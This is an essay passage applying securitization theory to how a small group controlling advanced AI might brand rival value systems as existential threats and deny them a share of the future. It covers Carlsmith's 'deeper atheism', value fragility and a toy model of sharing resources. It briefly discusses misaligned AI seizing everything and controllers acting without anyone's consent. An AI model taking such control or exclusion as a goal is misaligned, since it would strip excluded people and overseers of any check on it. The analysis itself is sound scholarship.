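# Securitization theory and the framing of rival value systems as existential threats

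## What securitization theory says, and why it bears on sharing the future

Securitization theory is an approach within international relations that studies how people come to accept that an issue threatens survival, and how their acceptance frees those in charge from rules that would normally bind them. This process matters if a few people, companies or states end up deciding what the most capable AI systems do, because these AI controllers may also decide which value systems receive a share of the post-AI future. A value system here means a fairly coherent set of views about what is good and how the future should be used. Its share means the resources and influence its holders would command after AI has transformed the economy and politics. The strongest reason controllers could give for denying a value system any share is that it threatens everything else. Claims that its holders are mistaken,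 few or wasteful are mostly reasons for a smaller share.

Existing disputes about AI suggest who might face such a charge. Accelerationists hold that developers should build AI as fast as possible and that restraint is the greater danger. Successionists hold that AI replacing humanity could be acceptable or good. Opponents of either camp can say, with varying plausibility, that its victory would end everything they care about, and accelerationists can say much the same of people who want to slow down. The possibility of lock-in, where nobody can realistically change a set of values or institutions any more, raises the stakes. If lock-in came soon after powerful AI, a value system that the people controlling the AI had already excluded might stay excluded permanently.

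The founders of securitization theory wrote about Cold War Europe, pollution and national identity, not AI, so applying their concepts to the division of a post-AI future is an extrapolation. It may need revising wherever the two situations differ, most obviously if whoever controls AI turns out not to need anyone's consent.

### The argument over the word "security"

The theory grew out of a disagreement about what "security" should cover. Traditionalists limited the word to military matters. The review article *‘Securitization’ revisited* cites Stephen Walt's definition of security studies as "the study of the threat, use, and control of military force". During the 1980s other scholars wanted to include much more. Johan Galtung and Jan Øberg, for instance, proposed defining security as the combined defence of four human needs: survival, development, freedom and identity.

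After 1989 the security establishment took up the wider agenda too. In his 1995 chapter *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Ole Wæver recounts how the strategic studies journal *Survival* devoted a special issue to non-military matters in late 1989, with articles on the economy, the environment, migration and drugs. He reads this as a search for new security problems to replace the old ones. Around the same time, US Secretary of State James Baker was calling environmental problems threats to the security of American citizens.

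Wæver had no wish to go back to counting tanks. His complaint was that the wideners took the meaning of "security" for granted, assumed that more of it was always better, and then added items to the list. If every unmet need is a security problem, the word no longer picks anything out. It also brings a history with it. To call something a security issue still evokes a threat and a defence, with the state as the defender, and Wæver doubted that this was a good way to deal with, say, environmental damage. Pollution is mostly unintended, whereas the field of security grew up around contests of will, in which one side tries to impose itself on another. (A rival value system fits that older picture rather better than pollution does, since it has adherents who want something.)

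Barry Buzan, Wæver's colleague in Copenhagen, was friendlier to widening but also wanted a criterion. In remarks that Foreign Affairs and International Trade Canada published, he denies that military affairs are intrinsically about security. In his account, a security issue arises when a big threat to something a group values highly leads to a call for extreme measures.

### Security as a speech act

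Wæver proposed studying what happens when somebody in authority invokes security, rather than asking what security really consists of. He borrowed the tools from the philosopher J. L. Austin, whose lectures *How to Do Things with Words* (1962) examined cases in which "to say something is to do something", a phrase quoted in E-International Relations' *The Absence of Methodology in Securitisation Theory*. Two of Austin's examples are saying "I do" at a wedding and naming a ship. A person who says "I do" is entering into a marriage rather than reporting one. Stritzel (2007), in *Towards a Theory of Securitization*, explains that such utterances have "felicity conditions" instead of truth conditions. "I do" is neither true nor false, but it misfires if the speaker is already married or the ceremony is a rehearsal.

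Austin also distinguished the act of saying something (locutionary) from what a speaker does in saying it (illocutionary) and what the speaker brings about by saying it (perlocutionary). A borrower who promises to repay a loan takes on an obligation in promising. The promise may also reassure the lender, but that perlocutionary effect is not guaranteed.

Wæver treats security as an illocutionary act, one performed by speaking. By calling a development a security problem, a representative of the state claims "a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block it". Wæver adds that the state and its elites ultimately define the scope of that right themselves. They can therefore change the rules while others are opposing them.

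Scholars still dispute how much the utterance achieves by itself. Stritzel finds two theories mixed together in the Copenhagen texts. In one, words have a force of their own and can create authority that the speaker did not previously have. In the other, which Stritzel wants to develop, a speaker with an existing position negotiates with listeners inside an existing context. Vuori (2025), in *Securitization as a context-changing speech act*, describes a 35-year debate that has split along similar lines, into "philosophical" and "sociological" interpretations. The choice would affect how one studies AI controllers. If words can create authority, a company with no recognised role in deciding humanity's future might acquire one by announcing an emergency. If they mostly draw on existing authority, researchers would look at the standing the company had before it spoke.

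### The working parts

In 1998 Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde turned the proposal into a method in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, the book that gave the Copenhagen School (the scholars around Buzan and Wæver) its standard vocabulary. As Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) summarises it, they sorted issues into three categories. Governments and the public leave a non-political issue alone. A political issue calls for public decisions and resources, and people argue about it under the normal rules. A securitized issue has moved beyond those rules because people treat it as a matter of survival. An issue can move between these categories in either direction.

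Wæver's own clearest case, the communist governments of Central and Eastern Europe before 1989, can illustrate each part of the theory. He was writing three years before the theory's full vocabulary existed, so applying some of its terms to the case is a reconstruction.

The securitizing actor is whoever presents something as an existential threat. In principle anyone can try, but the actor is usually someone whose office or reputation gives the claim authority. In the Eastern bloc, this was the party leadership.

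The referent object is the thing that the actor says is in danger and has a right to survive. Eastern leaders spoke of "order", by which they meant the survival of the socialist system and, as Wæver points out, of its elites. In 1995 he still insisted that the concept of security refers to the state. The 1998 book relaxed this and accepted referent objects in five sectors (military, political, economic, societal and environmental), including a dominant ideology, a religious community and the planetary climate. Without that change, the theory would hardly apply to value systems.

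The threat is whatever the actor says could destroy the referent object. It has to be existential, which for a state means that it could end the state's existence as a sovereign unit, even if every building and citizen survived. The two sides of the East-West relationship treated different things as security issues. Eastern regimes regarded almost all contact between their societies and the West as potentially dangerous in this sense, while Western governments, which had firmer support at home, worried mainly about Soviet military power.

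If failure on one question would make all the others irrelevant, that question is urgent and has to come first. Wæver describes how invoking security turned a specific challenge into a matter of principle. A quarrel about foreign newspapers, for example, could become a test of whether the regime would survive.

The audience is the people whose acceptance the actor needs before the measures can go ahead, and it need not be the public. An Eastern leader, for example, needed above all an inner circle that shared a worldview, because its cohesion allowed the leader to mobilise the police and the army. The 1998 book treats the concept of audience only briefly, and later scholars have found it hard to define.

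Exceptional measures are actions that break rules that would otherwise bind the actor. In the Eastern bloc, they ranged from domestic repression to, in extreme cases, intervention by what Wæver calls "friends with tanks". The Copenhagen School typically emphasizes these dramatic exceptions, while the Paris School around Didier Bigo looks for security in the daily work of officials.

### When a move succeeds

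An actor who presents something as an existential threat makes a securitizing move. Floyd's *Security and the Environment* sets out the standard position that this move becomes a complete securitization only when the designated audience accepts it. A government can therefore warn of mortal danger for years without securitizing anything if its audience does not accept the warning.

It is somewhat unclear how much must follow a securitizing claim for the securitization to succeed. According to the 1998 book, in a passage quoted in *‘Securitization’ revisited*, the claim need only gain enough resonance to make it possible to legitimise emergency measures. Floyd reads the Copenhagen School as counting a securitization successful only when someone breaks binding rules and takes emergency measures. It seems safest to treat the claim, its acceptance and the resulting action separately. If the head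 of an AI company gave a speech calling successionism a mortal danger to humanity, that would be a securitizing move. If the company's board, or a government with power over it, came to agree that successionists could therefore lose rights which everyone else keeps, the audience would have accepted the move. Whether anyone then took those rights away would be a separate question.

Wæver's example of failed securitization is Eastern Europe in 1989. The regimes had long lacked legitimacy, and he considers their dismal economic record a necessary but not sufficient condition of the collapse. The new element was a loss of support within the elites. In earlier crises the party had sacrificed the old leader, and the new one had won back its loyalty by calling for the restoration of order. In 1989 nobody wanted to take the central position from which that call had to be made. This explanation is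 persuasive, but it came after the event, and Wæver concedes that the collapse surprised analysts of speech acts too, though in retrospect he thinks it should not have. The case also shows that an actor who declares that survival is at stake in order to block one particular challenge puts its general authority at risk, and can lose that authority without blocking the challenge.

The 1998 book lists "facilitating conditions" that make success more likely, modeled on Austin's felicity conditions. The claim has to take the right form, which Stritzel describes as a rhetoric of survival, priority of action and urgency. An example is "if we lose this, nothing else will matter", as opposed to "this policy is unwise". The speaker's position also matters, since audiences grant some people more authority than others to pronounce on danger. So do features of the alleged threat, since it is easier to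 make the claim about an army massing at a border than about a slow change in rainfall. These conditions don't guarantee acceptance, but AI controllers' position would probably give them an initial advantage, because outsiders already depend on them for much of what they know about the most capable systems.

### The question the theory leaves open

These conditions do not require the claim to be true. In a passage that Floyd reproduces, Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde state that they do not try to "peek behind this to decide whether it is really a threat", because they thought doing so would turn their approach into a theory of perceptions and misperceptions. They wanted to know who securitizes, on what issues, under what conditions and with what effects, which an analyst can investigate without settling whether the danger exists.

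This approach makes sense because people's acceptance of something as a threat doesn't always match how dangerous it is. Far more people die in traffic accidents each year than in terrorist attacks, as Critical Legal Thinking observes, yet governments have used terrorism, and not road deaths, to justify suspending civil rights and conducting large-scale surveillance. George W. Bush persuaded a majority of Americans that Saddam Hussein held usable weapons of mass destruction. The claim was wrong, but its acceptance helped make war possible.

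The restriction also means that showing someone has securitized accelerationism would not show that accelerationism is harmless, since true alarms can have the same form, kind of speaker and effects as false ones. The Copenhagen School regards securitization as bad in most cases because of its usual consequences for open politics, not because the alarms are false. Floyd objects that the school's framework leaves no room for asking what ought to be securitized, a question that calls for moral argument as well as evidence about the threat.

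### Survival and division

If AI controllers accepted a claim that their survival was at stake, they would see the future as a contest to win or lose. Wæver derives the logic of security from Clausewitz's account of war, a test of wills in which each side is driven to use everything it has and the outcome is victory or defeat. But the future can also be divided. People with different values can split resources, and they can practise moral trade, an exchange that leaves each side better off by its own values. If one group cares mostly about wild places on Earth and another mostly about distant galaxies, each can give up what it values little for what it values a lot. Such bargains become much harder to defend once one side accepts that the other is a mortal threat, because even a small share then looks like a weapon an enemy could use.

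Desecuritization is the reverse process, in which people stop describing an issue as a matter of survival and return it to ordinary politics. Wæver's example is the détente of the 1970s and 1980s. Western governments tried to remove some of the threats to the Eastern regimes, and with them some of the regimes' excuses, so that contact across the border could be negotiated.

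## How a value system comes to count as an existential threat

Most differences in values never become questions of survival. Vegetarians live next door to butchers, and believers work alongside atheists, although each may think the other badly wrong about something important. Presenting a rival value system as a mortal danger therefore takes a further claim beyond the fact that its holders want different things. Security scholars have described one such claim, a community's belief that its identity or faith can die. Writers on existential risk have supplied another, that humanity could lose its whole future. Parts of their reasoning, if followed far enough, turn even a small disagreement about what is good into a reason to fear anyone else who might gain power.

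### Identity as something that can die

During the 1990s the Copenhagen School began to separate the security of societies from the security of states. Wæver judges a state's survival by its sovereignty and a society's by its identity, without which the society could no longer "live as itself". Theiler defines this "societal security" as the survival of a social group's culture, language and identity.

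In Europe the groups that make such claims are mostly nations. But Wæver (2008), in *Toplumsal Güvenliğin Değişen Gündemi* (The Changing Agenda of Societal Security), points out that elsewhere the groups may be religious or racial, and that subcultures with a distinctive style of life also make such claims. His examples of referent objects include liberal values. A value system fits the idea of societal security best when its holders think of themselves as a group. People who independently believe that wilderness matters more than comfort share a value, but they may not have a shared identity to defend.

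The dangers that societies see in these cases often involve no violence. Wæver's first example is migration, such as Chinese migration to Tibet or Russian migration to Latvia, where the existing population fears that newcomers will change the place's identity. Another is the influence of a neighbouring culture, which can transform a people even if nobody moves. Neither danger requires anyone to intend harm. Holders of a value system could similarly fear that a more attractive rival will win over their children, or that a faster-growing one will outnumber them. If AI made it cheap to create large numbers of digital minds with chosen values, the fear of being outnumbered might become much more acute, though Wæver doesn't discuss this possibility.

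Responses to a perceived threat to identity can also be mild. When Denmark was coming to terms with European integration, television programmes and seminars on "Danishness" multiplied. Wæver reads them as a cultural form of security policy, in which people who could no longer expect the state to protect their identity tried to strengthen it themselves. This did not require taking away anyone's rights. People can therefore fear for their identity and still leave rivals alone, and anyone who wants to exclude those rivals needs a further argument.

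Securitization changes how people see the identity they are defending. Wæver observes that someone can be a carpenter, a father, a Bayern Munich supporter, a model-train enthusiast and a Bavarian, and will answer "who am I?" differently in different settings. Once a group treats one of these identities as a matter of survival, that identity tends to absorb the others. Identities change all the time, but people who defend one describe it as though it had always been there. Bill McSweeney's *Identity and Security* (1996) criticises the Copenhagen scholars' concept of society and proposes a different understanding of identity. Wæver answers the charge that his theory treats identities as fixed by saying that the actors themselves do this, and that it is a dangerous part of what they do. His answer seems right as far as it goes, and it also suggests what might happen to a rival value system.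 Its holders disagree with one another, revise their views and care about many other things, but a speaker who presents them as a mortal danger has reason to leave that out.

A state has a government to speak for it, but no institution has an undisputed right to represent a society. Wæver writes that society "is only there to be spoken for". Anyone can announce that it is in danger, and observers find out only afterwards how much support the speaker had. Wæver mentions neo-Nazis in Germany, who sometimes gained active support for such claims, and left-wing terrorists, who acted in the name of the people with hardly any. In Czechoslovakia in 1989, almost everyone briefly accepted Civic Forum, an unelected body, as the voice of society, but he considers such moments very rare. "Human values" have no elected representative either, so a company or government that claimed to defend them would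 be claiming a mandate that nobody could easily check.

### Faith and the enemy

*In Defence of Religion* (2000), by Carsten Bagge Laustsen and Ole Wæver, argues that believers who speak of mortal danger are often defending the true faith rather than their community or its customs. Defending the faith means protecting the possibility of worshipping rightly and, in some religions, of being saved. This raises the stakes beyond those of identity, because a believer who loses the way to salvation may have lost everything for ever, which is worse than a nation losing a language its members value greatly. Laustsen and Wæver also worry that protecting faith by security measures can harden it into ideology.

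Sheikh (2014), in *The Religious Challenge to Securitisation Theory*, objects that their picture of religion relies too heavily on a Western idea of religion as apolitical, and of faith as a line between the sacred and the profane. Many believers hold that their faith has consequences for law, property and government. Sheikh's objection matters even more for views about how to use the future, because these are inherently political. A person can practise a private faith while others run the world differently, but someone who believes that distant galaxies should contain as much happiness as possible needs resources to act on that belief. Rivals can then describe any request for a share of those resources as a bid for power.

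The fear may also be mutual. *Securitization Paradigm and Religion* (Cesari, 2026) examines both states that frame religious groups as security threats and religious actors who make securitizing claims of their own. Cesari argues that anxieties about identity become established over time as legal, political and religious practices.

The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who joined the Nazi Party in 1933, offered the best-known account of how such a difference turns into enmity. In *The Concept of the Political* he claimed that politics rests on the distinction between friend and enemy, much as morality rests on that between good and evil. In Schmitt's view, an enemy only has to be so intensely alien that violent conflict with him is possible. He need not be wicked or ugly, and may even be a useful trading partner. Any religious, moral or economic disagreement can become political in this sense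 once it is strong enough to sort people into opposing camps.

Schmitt has had considerable influence on security studies. Behnke's *Postmodernising Security* puts his concept of the political at the centre of its analysis of how security, sovereignty and statehood are related. Schmitt's account describes how people behave with some accuracy, since the same theological disagreement has led to polite debate at some times and to war at others. It is much weaker as a guide to whom one should fear. Schmitt held that only the parties to a conflict, and no general rule or neutral third party, can judge whether the other side means to negate their way of life. That leaves no way to tell a correct judgement from a paranoid one. Yet even Schmitt makes the adversary's hostility part of the judgement, so on his own terms someone who merely wants something else is not yet an enemy.

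### From one community to the whole future

Societal security concerns the survival of one group among many, and outsiders can acknowledge the group's fear without sharing it. The concept of existential risk permits a much larger claim. *Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2013 definition, which covers both the premature extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth and the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development".

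The second half of Bostrom's definition allows a value system to count as an existential threat. If humanity survived, grew rich and settled other star systems, but the people in charge locked in values under which none of this was any good, that would be an existential catastrophe by his definition, even if nobody had died. Deciding whether such a catastrophe has happened requires a view about which developments are desirable. People with different values will disagree about that, so some could see a flourishing future where others see a catastrophe.

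The definition still sets a high bar. The loss has to be permanent, so a bad government that later generations could replace would not count. It also has to be drastic, and losing a tenth of the future we hoped for does not seem drastic in any ordinary sense. A speaker who calls a rival value system an existential risk is therefore claiming that it threatens a permanent and drastic loss, as well as that it is wrong.

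Sears (2020), in *Existential Security*, made the link with securitization theory explicit. He argued that governments should treat human-made threats to civilization as a matter of security, and he proposed a framework whose referent object is humankind. He considered the existing alternatives inadequate and thought that the national security framework could even make the danger to humanity worse. The threats he covers range from the collapse of civilization to human extinction. This is narrower than Bostrom's definition in one respect, because it excludes a stable and prosperous civilization with the wrong values. On Sears's terms, a case for excluding a value system would have to show that its holders might bring about collapse or extinction, not just that their idea of the good life is unattractive.

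Hobson and Corry welcome Sears's attempt to spell out what others in the field had left implicit, but they regard "existential security" as itself a securitizing move. To protect humanity, somebody has to say what humanity is and what its interests are. In the past, people who claimed to speak for humanity or civilization have excluded others, for instance by classing them as savages who belonged to nature. Hobson and Corry ask whether the new framework might serve "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity". They call it a Schmittian lesson that defining humanity and choosing the means to secure it both increase the power of whoever does the choosing. Schmitt himself made the related point that humanity has no enemy on this planet, so a state that fights in its name takes the word for itself and denies it to its opponent.

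Hobson and Corry base their warning on general history and do not present a case in which concern about existential risk has already led to such an abuse. They also do not claim that the dangers are imaginary. An asteroid on course for Earth would threaten everyone's projects, whoever announced it. The worry has much more force when the supposed danger is a set of values, because some people hold those values. A campaign to protect humanity from the values has to exclude those people's view of a good future from what humanity wants.

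Hobson and Corry also distinguish threats from risks. A threat involves a direct chain of harm, such as an army preparing to invade, while a risk concerns the conditions that would make some later harm possible. If protection against risks takes on the urgency of protection against threats, measures can reach people who have done no harm and plan none, because their position would allow them to do harm one day. In a post-AI future, "they are preparing to seize what is ours" would describe a threat, while "if they own anything, they might one day be able to" would describe a risk that every owner poses.

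Bostrom's Vulnerable World Hypothesis (2019) shows how extensive the resulting measures could be. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. If such a technology were easy to use, a few people willing to cause mass destruction could be enough, and any large population probably contains some. Bostrom concludes that a civilization in this position would need far stronger preventive policing and global governance to be safe. Hobson and Corry, who are critics, see the hypothesis as the most dramatic sign so far of where an uncritical embrace of security might lead: planet-wide surveillance and pre-emptive policing of small details of life. Bostrom's own argument is conditional, since it describes what safety would require if the hypothesis were true. It is also an argument for watching everybody,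 because destructive intentions are hard to spot in advance. Using it to justify excluding one value system would require showing that its holders are much more likely than others to use such a technology.

### Carlsmith's deeper atheism

None of these claims connects "their values are wrong" to "the future would be worthless if they had power". The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essay *An even deeper atheism* (2024) examines an argument that would connect the two. It starts from the standard case for fearing misaligned AI, which owes much to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In the usual thought experiment, a very powerful AI wants as many paperclips as possible and turns everything in reach, including people, into paperclips. Carlsmith asks what happens if we apply the same reasoning to human beings.

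The first premise is that value is fragile. Yudkowsky argues that human values have several components, and that a future lacking just one could be almost worthless. Without boredom, for example, our descendants might spend eternity replaying a single perfect experience. If they didn't care about contact with reality, they might live in machines that feed them pleasant illusions. Without consciousness, nobody would be there to enjoy anything.

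The closest thing to a formal argument that Carlsmith has found for this premise is a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim at it. Let U stand for what we really value and V for a slightly wrong copy. Among the options people normally choose between, outcomes that score well on V also score well on U. A superintelligent optimizer searches a vastly larger space for the outcome with the highest V, and there the two scores may no longer be correlated. If they aren't, knowing that an outcome maximizes V gives us no information about its U, so we should expect it to have the U of a random arrangement of matter, which is roughly zero.

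The second premise is that human value systems diverge at the extremes too. Carlsmith borrows a comparison from the writer Scott Alexander, in which moral theories resemble train lines that share a track through the middle of the San Francisco Bay Area and end in towns on opposite sides of the map. In everyday cases, they all support giving to charity and not stealing from the poor. Taken to the limit, one theory implies filling the universe with drugged rats, while another implies singing hymns for ever inside giant jewelled cubes. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, also diverge from negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. The two groups have similar bodies and habits of thought, and often read the same blogs. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians might fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians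 might prefer an empty one.

Reflection may not make diverging values converge again. Yudkowsky believes that failed predictions correct an agent's false beliefs, but that nothing comparable corrects its ultimate goals. An AI that thinks through its own messy motives could therefore settle on almost any goal. Carlsmith points out that human motives are messy too, and asks what would keep people's values from diverging. Even two classical utilitarians might end up with slightly different conceptions of perfect pleasure. Besides, many people mostly want good things for themselves and their families, which leads to conflict even without unusual philosophical views.

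If both premises hold, and if someone will eventually shape the whole future according to a single set of values, then other people begin to look like the paperclip AI, and only my own values seem safe. The same reasoning applies to my future self, since my values might shift after I read a book or fall in love, so I could trust only my present self with the future. This is the "deeper atheism" of the title. Yudkowsky lacks faith in a benevolent universe but has some trust in human hearts, which the deeper atheist lacks.

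Carlsmith explores this conclusion without endorsing it. He says that Yudkowsky doesn't hold it either, and that one can question the premises in many ways. He thinks that many people, given supreme power, would create a far better world than one full of paperclips. But he argues that ideas common in discussions of AI tend to lead people to treat more and more agents as enemies, and that people who use these ideas need to say where they would stop.

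### Where the argument can be stopped

The fragility premise is open to doubt. Carlsmith himself says that the Goodhart argument is not airtight, because it needs an account of when and why the two scores diverge. He also cites the researcher Katja Grace, who notes that Yudkowsky's examples are all slightly wrong in a very particular way, in that each deletes an entire component. A face without a nose hardly looks like a face, but machine-learning systems that imitate faces don't usually leave out the nose. Nobody has settled the empirical question of whether two people's values differ the way two ordinary faces do, or the way a face differs from one without a nose.

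Some of Carlsmith's friends see nothing wrong with endlessly repeated bliss or pleasant illusions, which Yudkowsky lists among the ways to lose everything. Carlsmith does not share their enthusiasm for experience machines, but he would still strongly prefer such a universe to one full of paperclips. If that is a reasonable reaction, then a future shaped by somewhat wrong human values could be disappointing but still very valuable.

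People might also converge on reflection, wanting similar things once they had thought longer, learned more and sorted out their contradictions. They share genes, brains and ways of growing up, and some of their disagreements rest on factual mistakes. But Carlsmith calls strong convergence a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended properly. The two kinds of utilitarians are evidence against it, since they have reflected more than most people and still disagree widely. A weaker form of convergence is more plausible and may be enough. People could still want different futures, as long as each found a fair amount of value in what the others wanted.

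A related reply is that people's concerns already overlap. Nearly everyone wants a breathable atmosphere, and most people care to some extent about whether others get what they want. If Alice wants Bob to get what he wants, then a future optimized for Alice contains something for Bob however hard she optimizes, because his getting what he wants is part of her goal and doesn't just coincide with it in ordinary circumstances. This addresses the Goodhart argument directly. Its weakness is that Alice's concern for Bob has so far existed in a world where she needed other people, and great power might change her.

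In a comment under Carlsmith's essay, one reader objects that the fear of others' values would also condemn ordinary population growth, since every newborn child dilutes everyone else's relative power and will have somewhat different values. The reader doubts that a world of 800 million people would be better for him than a world of 8 billion, even from a selfish point of view. More people means more trade, specialisation and invention, so each person can end up with a smaller fraction of a much larger total. The objection is convincing for the world we live in, but it is less clear that it applies to a very distant future in which everything useful has been invented and all that remains is to divide a fixed number of galaxies. The reader also makes an exception for newcomers who are warlike or who form a natural coalition against those already there, but this would be a fact about their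 behaviour that could not be inferred from a difference in values.

Trade helps even people whose values don't overlap. In a population where everyone wants plenty of good food for themselves and nobody minds if the others starve, each person's ideal future would be worthless to the rest. They would still agree to build a machine that feeds everybody, because each person needs their wishes to be included but doesn't need to be in charge. A modest share of resources would also satisfy many other human wishes. A family that wants long, healthy and interesting lives could use only a tiny part of one solar system, and would lose nothing if others had the rest.

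Some values do not saturate in this way. A classical utilitarian who thinks that twice as many happy minds are twice as good will always want more resources, and would count every galaxy in other hands as a loss. Carlsmith's discussion of power suggests why people may overestimate the loss from sharing. He observes that much of the horror in these arguments comes from imagining that some agent becomes dictator of the universe and then optimizes without limit. People have never had identical values, and they live together partly because checks and balances keep any one of them from gaining absolute power. The argument is much weaker if no agent gains that power.

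Carlsmith warns against taking too much comfort from this. AI could upset the existing balance of power, and a world with many powerful agents is not automatically a good one. Yudkowsky expects misaligned AIs to be so much stronger than humans that humans would have nothing to offer in a bargain. Carlsmith is sympathetic to the general point that people tend to fare badly when agents indifferent to them hold nearly all the power. This point also applies to disputes among humans over who receives a share of the future. If a small group controlled the most capable AI, the people it had called a threat and excluded for their values would be in the weak position that Yudkowsky fears for humanity.

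### What a rival's share would cost

A simple model can show how much depends on each assumption. It is an illustration and does not come from Carlsmith or the other writers above.

Let the value of a future in which our own values control everything be 1, and let an empty future be worth 0. Suppose that we give a rival value system a share s of all resources. Each unit that the rival uses is worth −k to us. If k is 0, we regard its projects as worthless, like paperclips. If k is positive, we regard them as harmful, and if k is negative, we see some good in them. Finally, with probability p the rival later seizes everything. The expected value of sharing is then

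V = (1 − p)[(1 − s) − ks] − pk

The expression in square brackets covers the case in which the division holds, where we get 1 − s from our own part and lose ks because of what the rival does with its part. The last term covers the case in which the rival takes everything and the whole future is worth −k to us. The table shows the results when the rival receives a tenth of all resources (s = 0.1).

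| What the rival is like | k | p | Value to us |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its projects are half as good as ours, and it keeps to its share | −0.5 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Its projects are worthless to us, and it keeps to its share | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Its projects are worthless to us, and it may seize everything | 0 | 0.3 | 0.63 |
| Its projects are extremely harmful, and it keeps to its share | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Its projects are extremely harmful, and it may seize everything | 9 | 0.3 | −2.70 |

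The second row matters most for Carlsmith's argument. Even if the deeper atheist is entirely right about fragility, and nothing a rival does has any value for us, we still keep nine-tenths of what we could have had, because worthless projects in one place don't spoil good projects elsewhere. The paperclip AI ruins the future because it takes everything, which in the model means that s or p equals 1. Fragility by itself only brings k up to 0.

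Rearranging the formula makes this easier to see:

V = 1 − (1 + k)[s + p(1 − s)]

The square bracket is now the fraction of the future that the rival can expect to end up with, counting both its agreed share and its chance of taking the rest. Our loss is that fraction multiplied by 1 + k. When k and p are both 0, the rival merely differs from us and we lose only its share, s. If s is a tenth, the loss is hard to describe as the drastic destruction in Bostrom's definition. To support the claim that a rival with a small share is an existential threat, a speaker needs evidence that k or p is high.

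A k of 9 is extreme, because it means that each unit of resources does nine times as much harm in the rival's hands as it would do good in ours. A group that wanted to create suffering on a vast scale might come close, but a group with unusual views about boredom or simulated pleasure would not. The relevant evidence for p is what the rival is able and willing to do, and whether anyone could enforce the division. A belief that the whole universe ought to look a certain way is weak evidence on its own. Missionary religions aim to convert everyone, yet most of their followers obey the law and respect other people's property.

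The model holds p fixed, although a larger share might make a seizure easier or give the rival more to lose from attempting one. It also omits gains from trade. Finally, it assumes that our own values deserve a score of 1, but someone who suspects they might be mistaken has an extra reason to let other people try something else.

The most serious omission is the risk that an excluded rival might fight back. Comparing the figures in the table with 1 assumes that we could deny the rival any share without consequences. If an excluded rival has a probability q of seizing everything, exclusion is worth 1 − (1 + k)q. Sharing is then better whenever q is greater than s + p(1 − s), where s is the rival's share and p is the probability that it takes the rest. For a rival with a tenth of the resources, this threshold is 10 percent if it would keep to its share and 37 percent if it would have a 30 percent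 chance of taking the rest. The threshold doesn't depend on k, as long as we would rather use the resources ourselves. If the rival's projects are more harmful, the expected losses from both policies grow in the same proportion. Evidence that a rival is hostile therefore shows that a great deal is at stake, but not that exclusion is safer.

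## Who has to accept the claim, and what changes if AI controllers need no consent

People who decided that a rival value system was too dangerous to receive a share of the future would still have to carry out that decision, which so far has always required other people. Police and clerks have to follow the orders, and colleagues, judges and neighbours have to put up with the result. In securitization theory, some of these people are the audience, whose acceptance turns an alarming speech into permission to act. If AI could do the work of the police and clerks, AI controllers might need much less permission, or none.

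### Why the theory needs an audience

A securitizing move needs an audience to succeed. Otherwise, a lone pamphleteer's alarm would count for as much as a defence minister's, and the speaker alone would decide what counts as a security issue. The Copenhagen School calls security "intersubjective", meaning that something becomes a security issue only when several people share that understanding of it.

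The school nevertheless said little about who the audience is. *‘Securitization’ revisited* collects complaints about this, including one from Wæver, who conceded that the term needs "a better definition and probably differentiation". Researchers also can't observe acceptance directly, so they need some outward sign of it. Nicole Jackson, who studied trafficking in people and narcotics in post-Soviet Central Asia, suggested using a change in policy. But policies can change a little or a lot, and a government can change them without persuading anybody. Stritzel adds that it is often unclear in practice which audience matters most, when it counts as persuaded, and what follows if there are several.

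Thierry Balzacq's article *The Three Faces of Securitization* (2005) treats securitization as persuasion, with the audience at its centre. Speakers choose words and timing to win over particular listeners, and their success depends on what those listeners already fear and what is happening around them. A warning about foreign agents that sounds absurd in a quiet year may sound obvious a week after a bombing. Balzacq therefore thinks Wæver relied too much on examples like marriage and betting, where saying the right words in the right setting is enough.

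In *How to Do Security with Words*, Vuori (2011) defends part of the older view by separating the act of warning people from whether the warning convinces them. In a later article, Vuori argues that a researcher can therefore tell from the act alone what kind of act it is, but not what effects it had.

### One speaker, several audiences

Balzacq also distinguished moral from formal support. Moral support is agreement, usually from the general public, that the speaker is right about the danger. Formal support is a mandate, such as a vote in parliament, from whichever body can authorise the measures.

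*Actor, audience(s) and emergency measures* (Roe 2008) applies this distinction to Britain's decision to join the invasion of Iraq. Roe divides securitization into a stage of identification, when people come to see something as a security issue, and a stage of mobilization, when they agree to extraordinary measures to deal with it. The idea that Iraqi weapons endangered Britain dated from the 1990s, and the public shared the government's low opinion of Saddam Hussein. But the public did not want a war, and there were massive demonstrations against one. Tony Blair went ahead because he had Parliament's formal support. Roe concludes that the public's moral support can be valuable, but that Parliament's formal support is more important.

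This case is only partly reassuring for a group that others call a threat. People can agree that successionism is dangerous without agreeing that successionists should lose anything, so it is hard to move from identification to mobilization. But public reluctance protects the group only if the body with formal power pays attention to it. In a private company, that body might be a board or a few large shareholders, whom the public did not elect.

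Mark Salter (2008) sorted audiences by the setting in which they hear a claim. According to *The Audience in Securitization Theory*, from the Institute for National Security Studies in Tel Aviv, he distinguishes elite, technocratic, scientific and popular settings, each with its own rules about who may speak and what counts as a good reason. Salter later used the model to explain why Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon plan to search large databases for signs of terrorism, failed in 2003. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld, the Pentagon's research agency and a review committee all supported it, but the Senate rejected it. Salter counts the Senate as the popular setting. The categories therefore seem rather loose, since senators are hardly less elite than a defense secretary. Still, it seems right that an argument can succeed with engineers and fail with legislators. An AI company that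 wanted to exclude a value system might give its engineers a risk estimate but appeal to voters' concern for their children.

Sarah Léonard and Christian Kaunert (2011) instead borrowed a model from public policy research, in which proposals depend on three "streams". In the problem stream, a government has to convince other decision makers. In the policy stream, it has to convince specialists and officials, who tend to respond to evidence and efficiency. The politics stream contains the general public, where the national mood, pressure groups and election results matter. Their example is a 2003 British proposal to process asylum seekers in transit centres outside the European Union. The government failed to convince other British politicians, its own asylum specialists, the other EU governments and much of the European public. The case therefore illustrates the model well, but it can't show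 which of these failures defeated the proposal.

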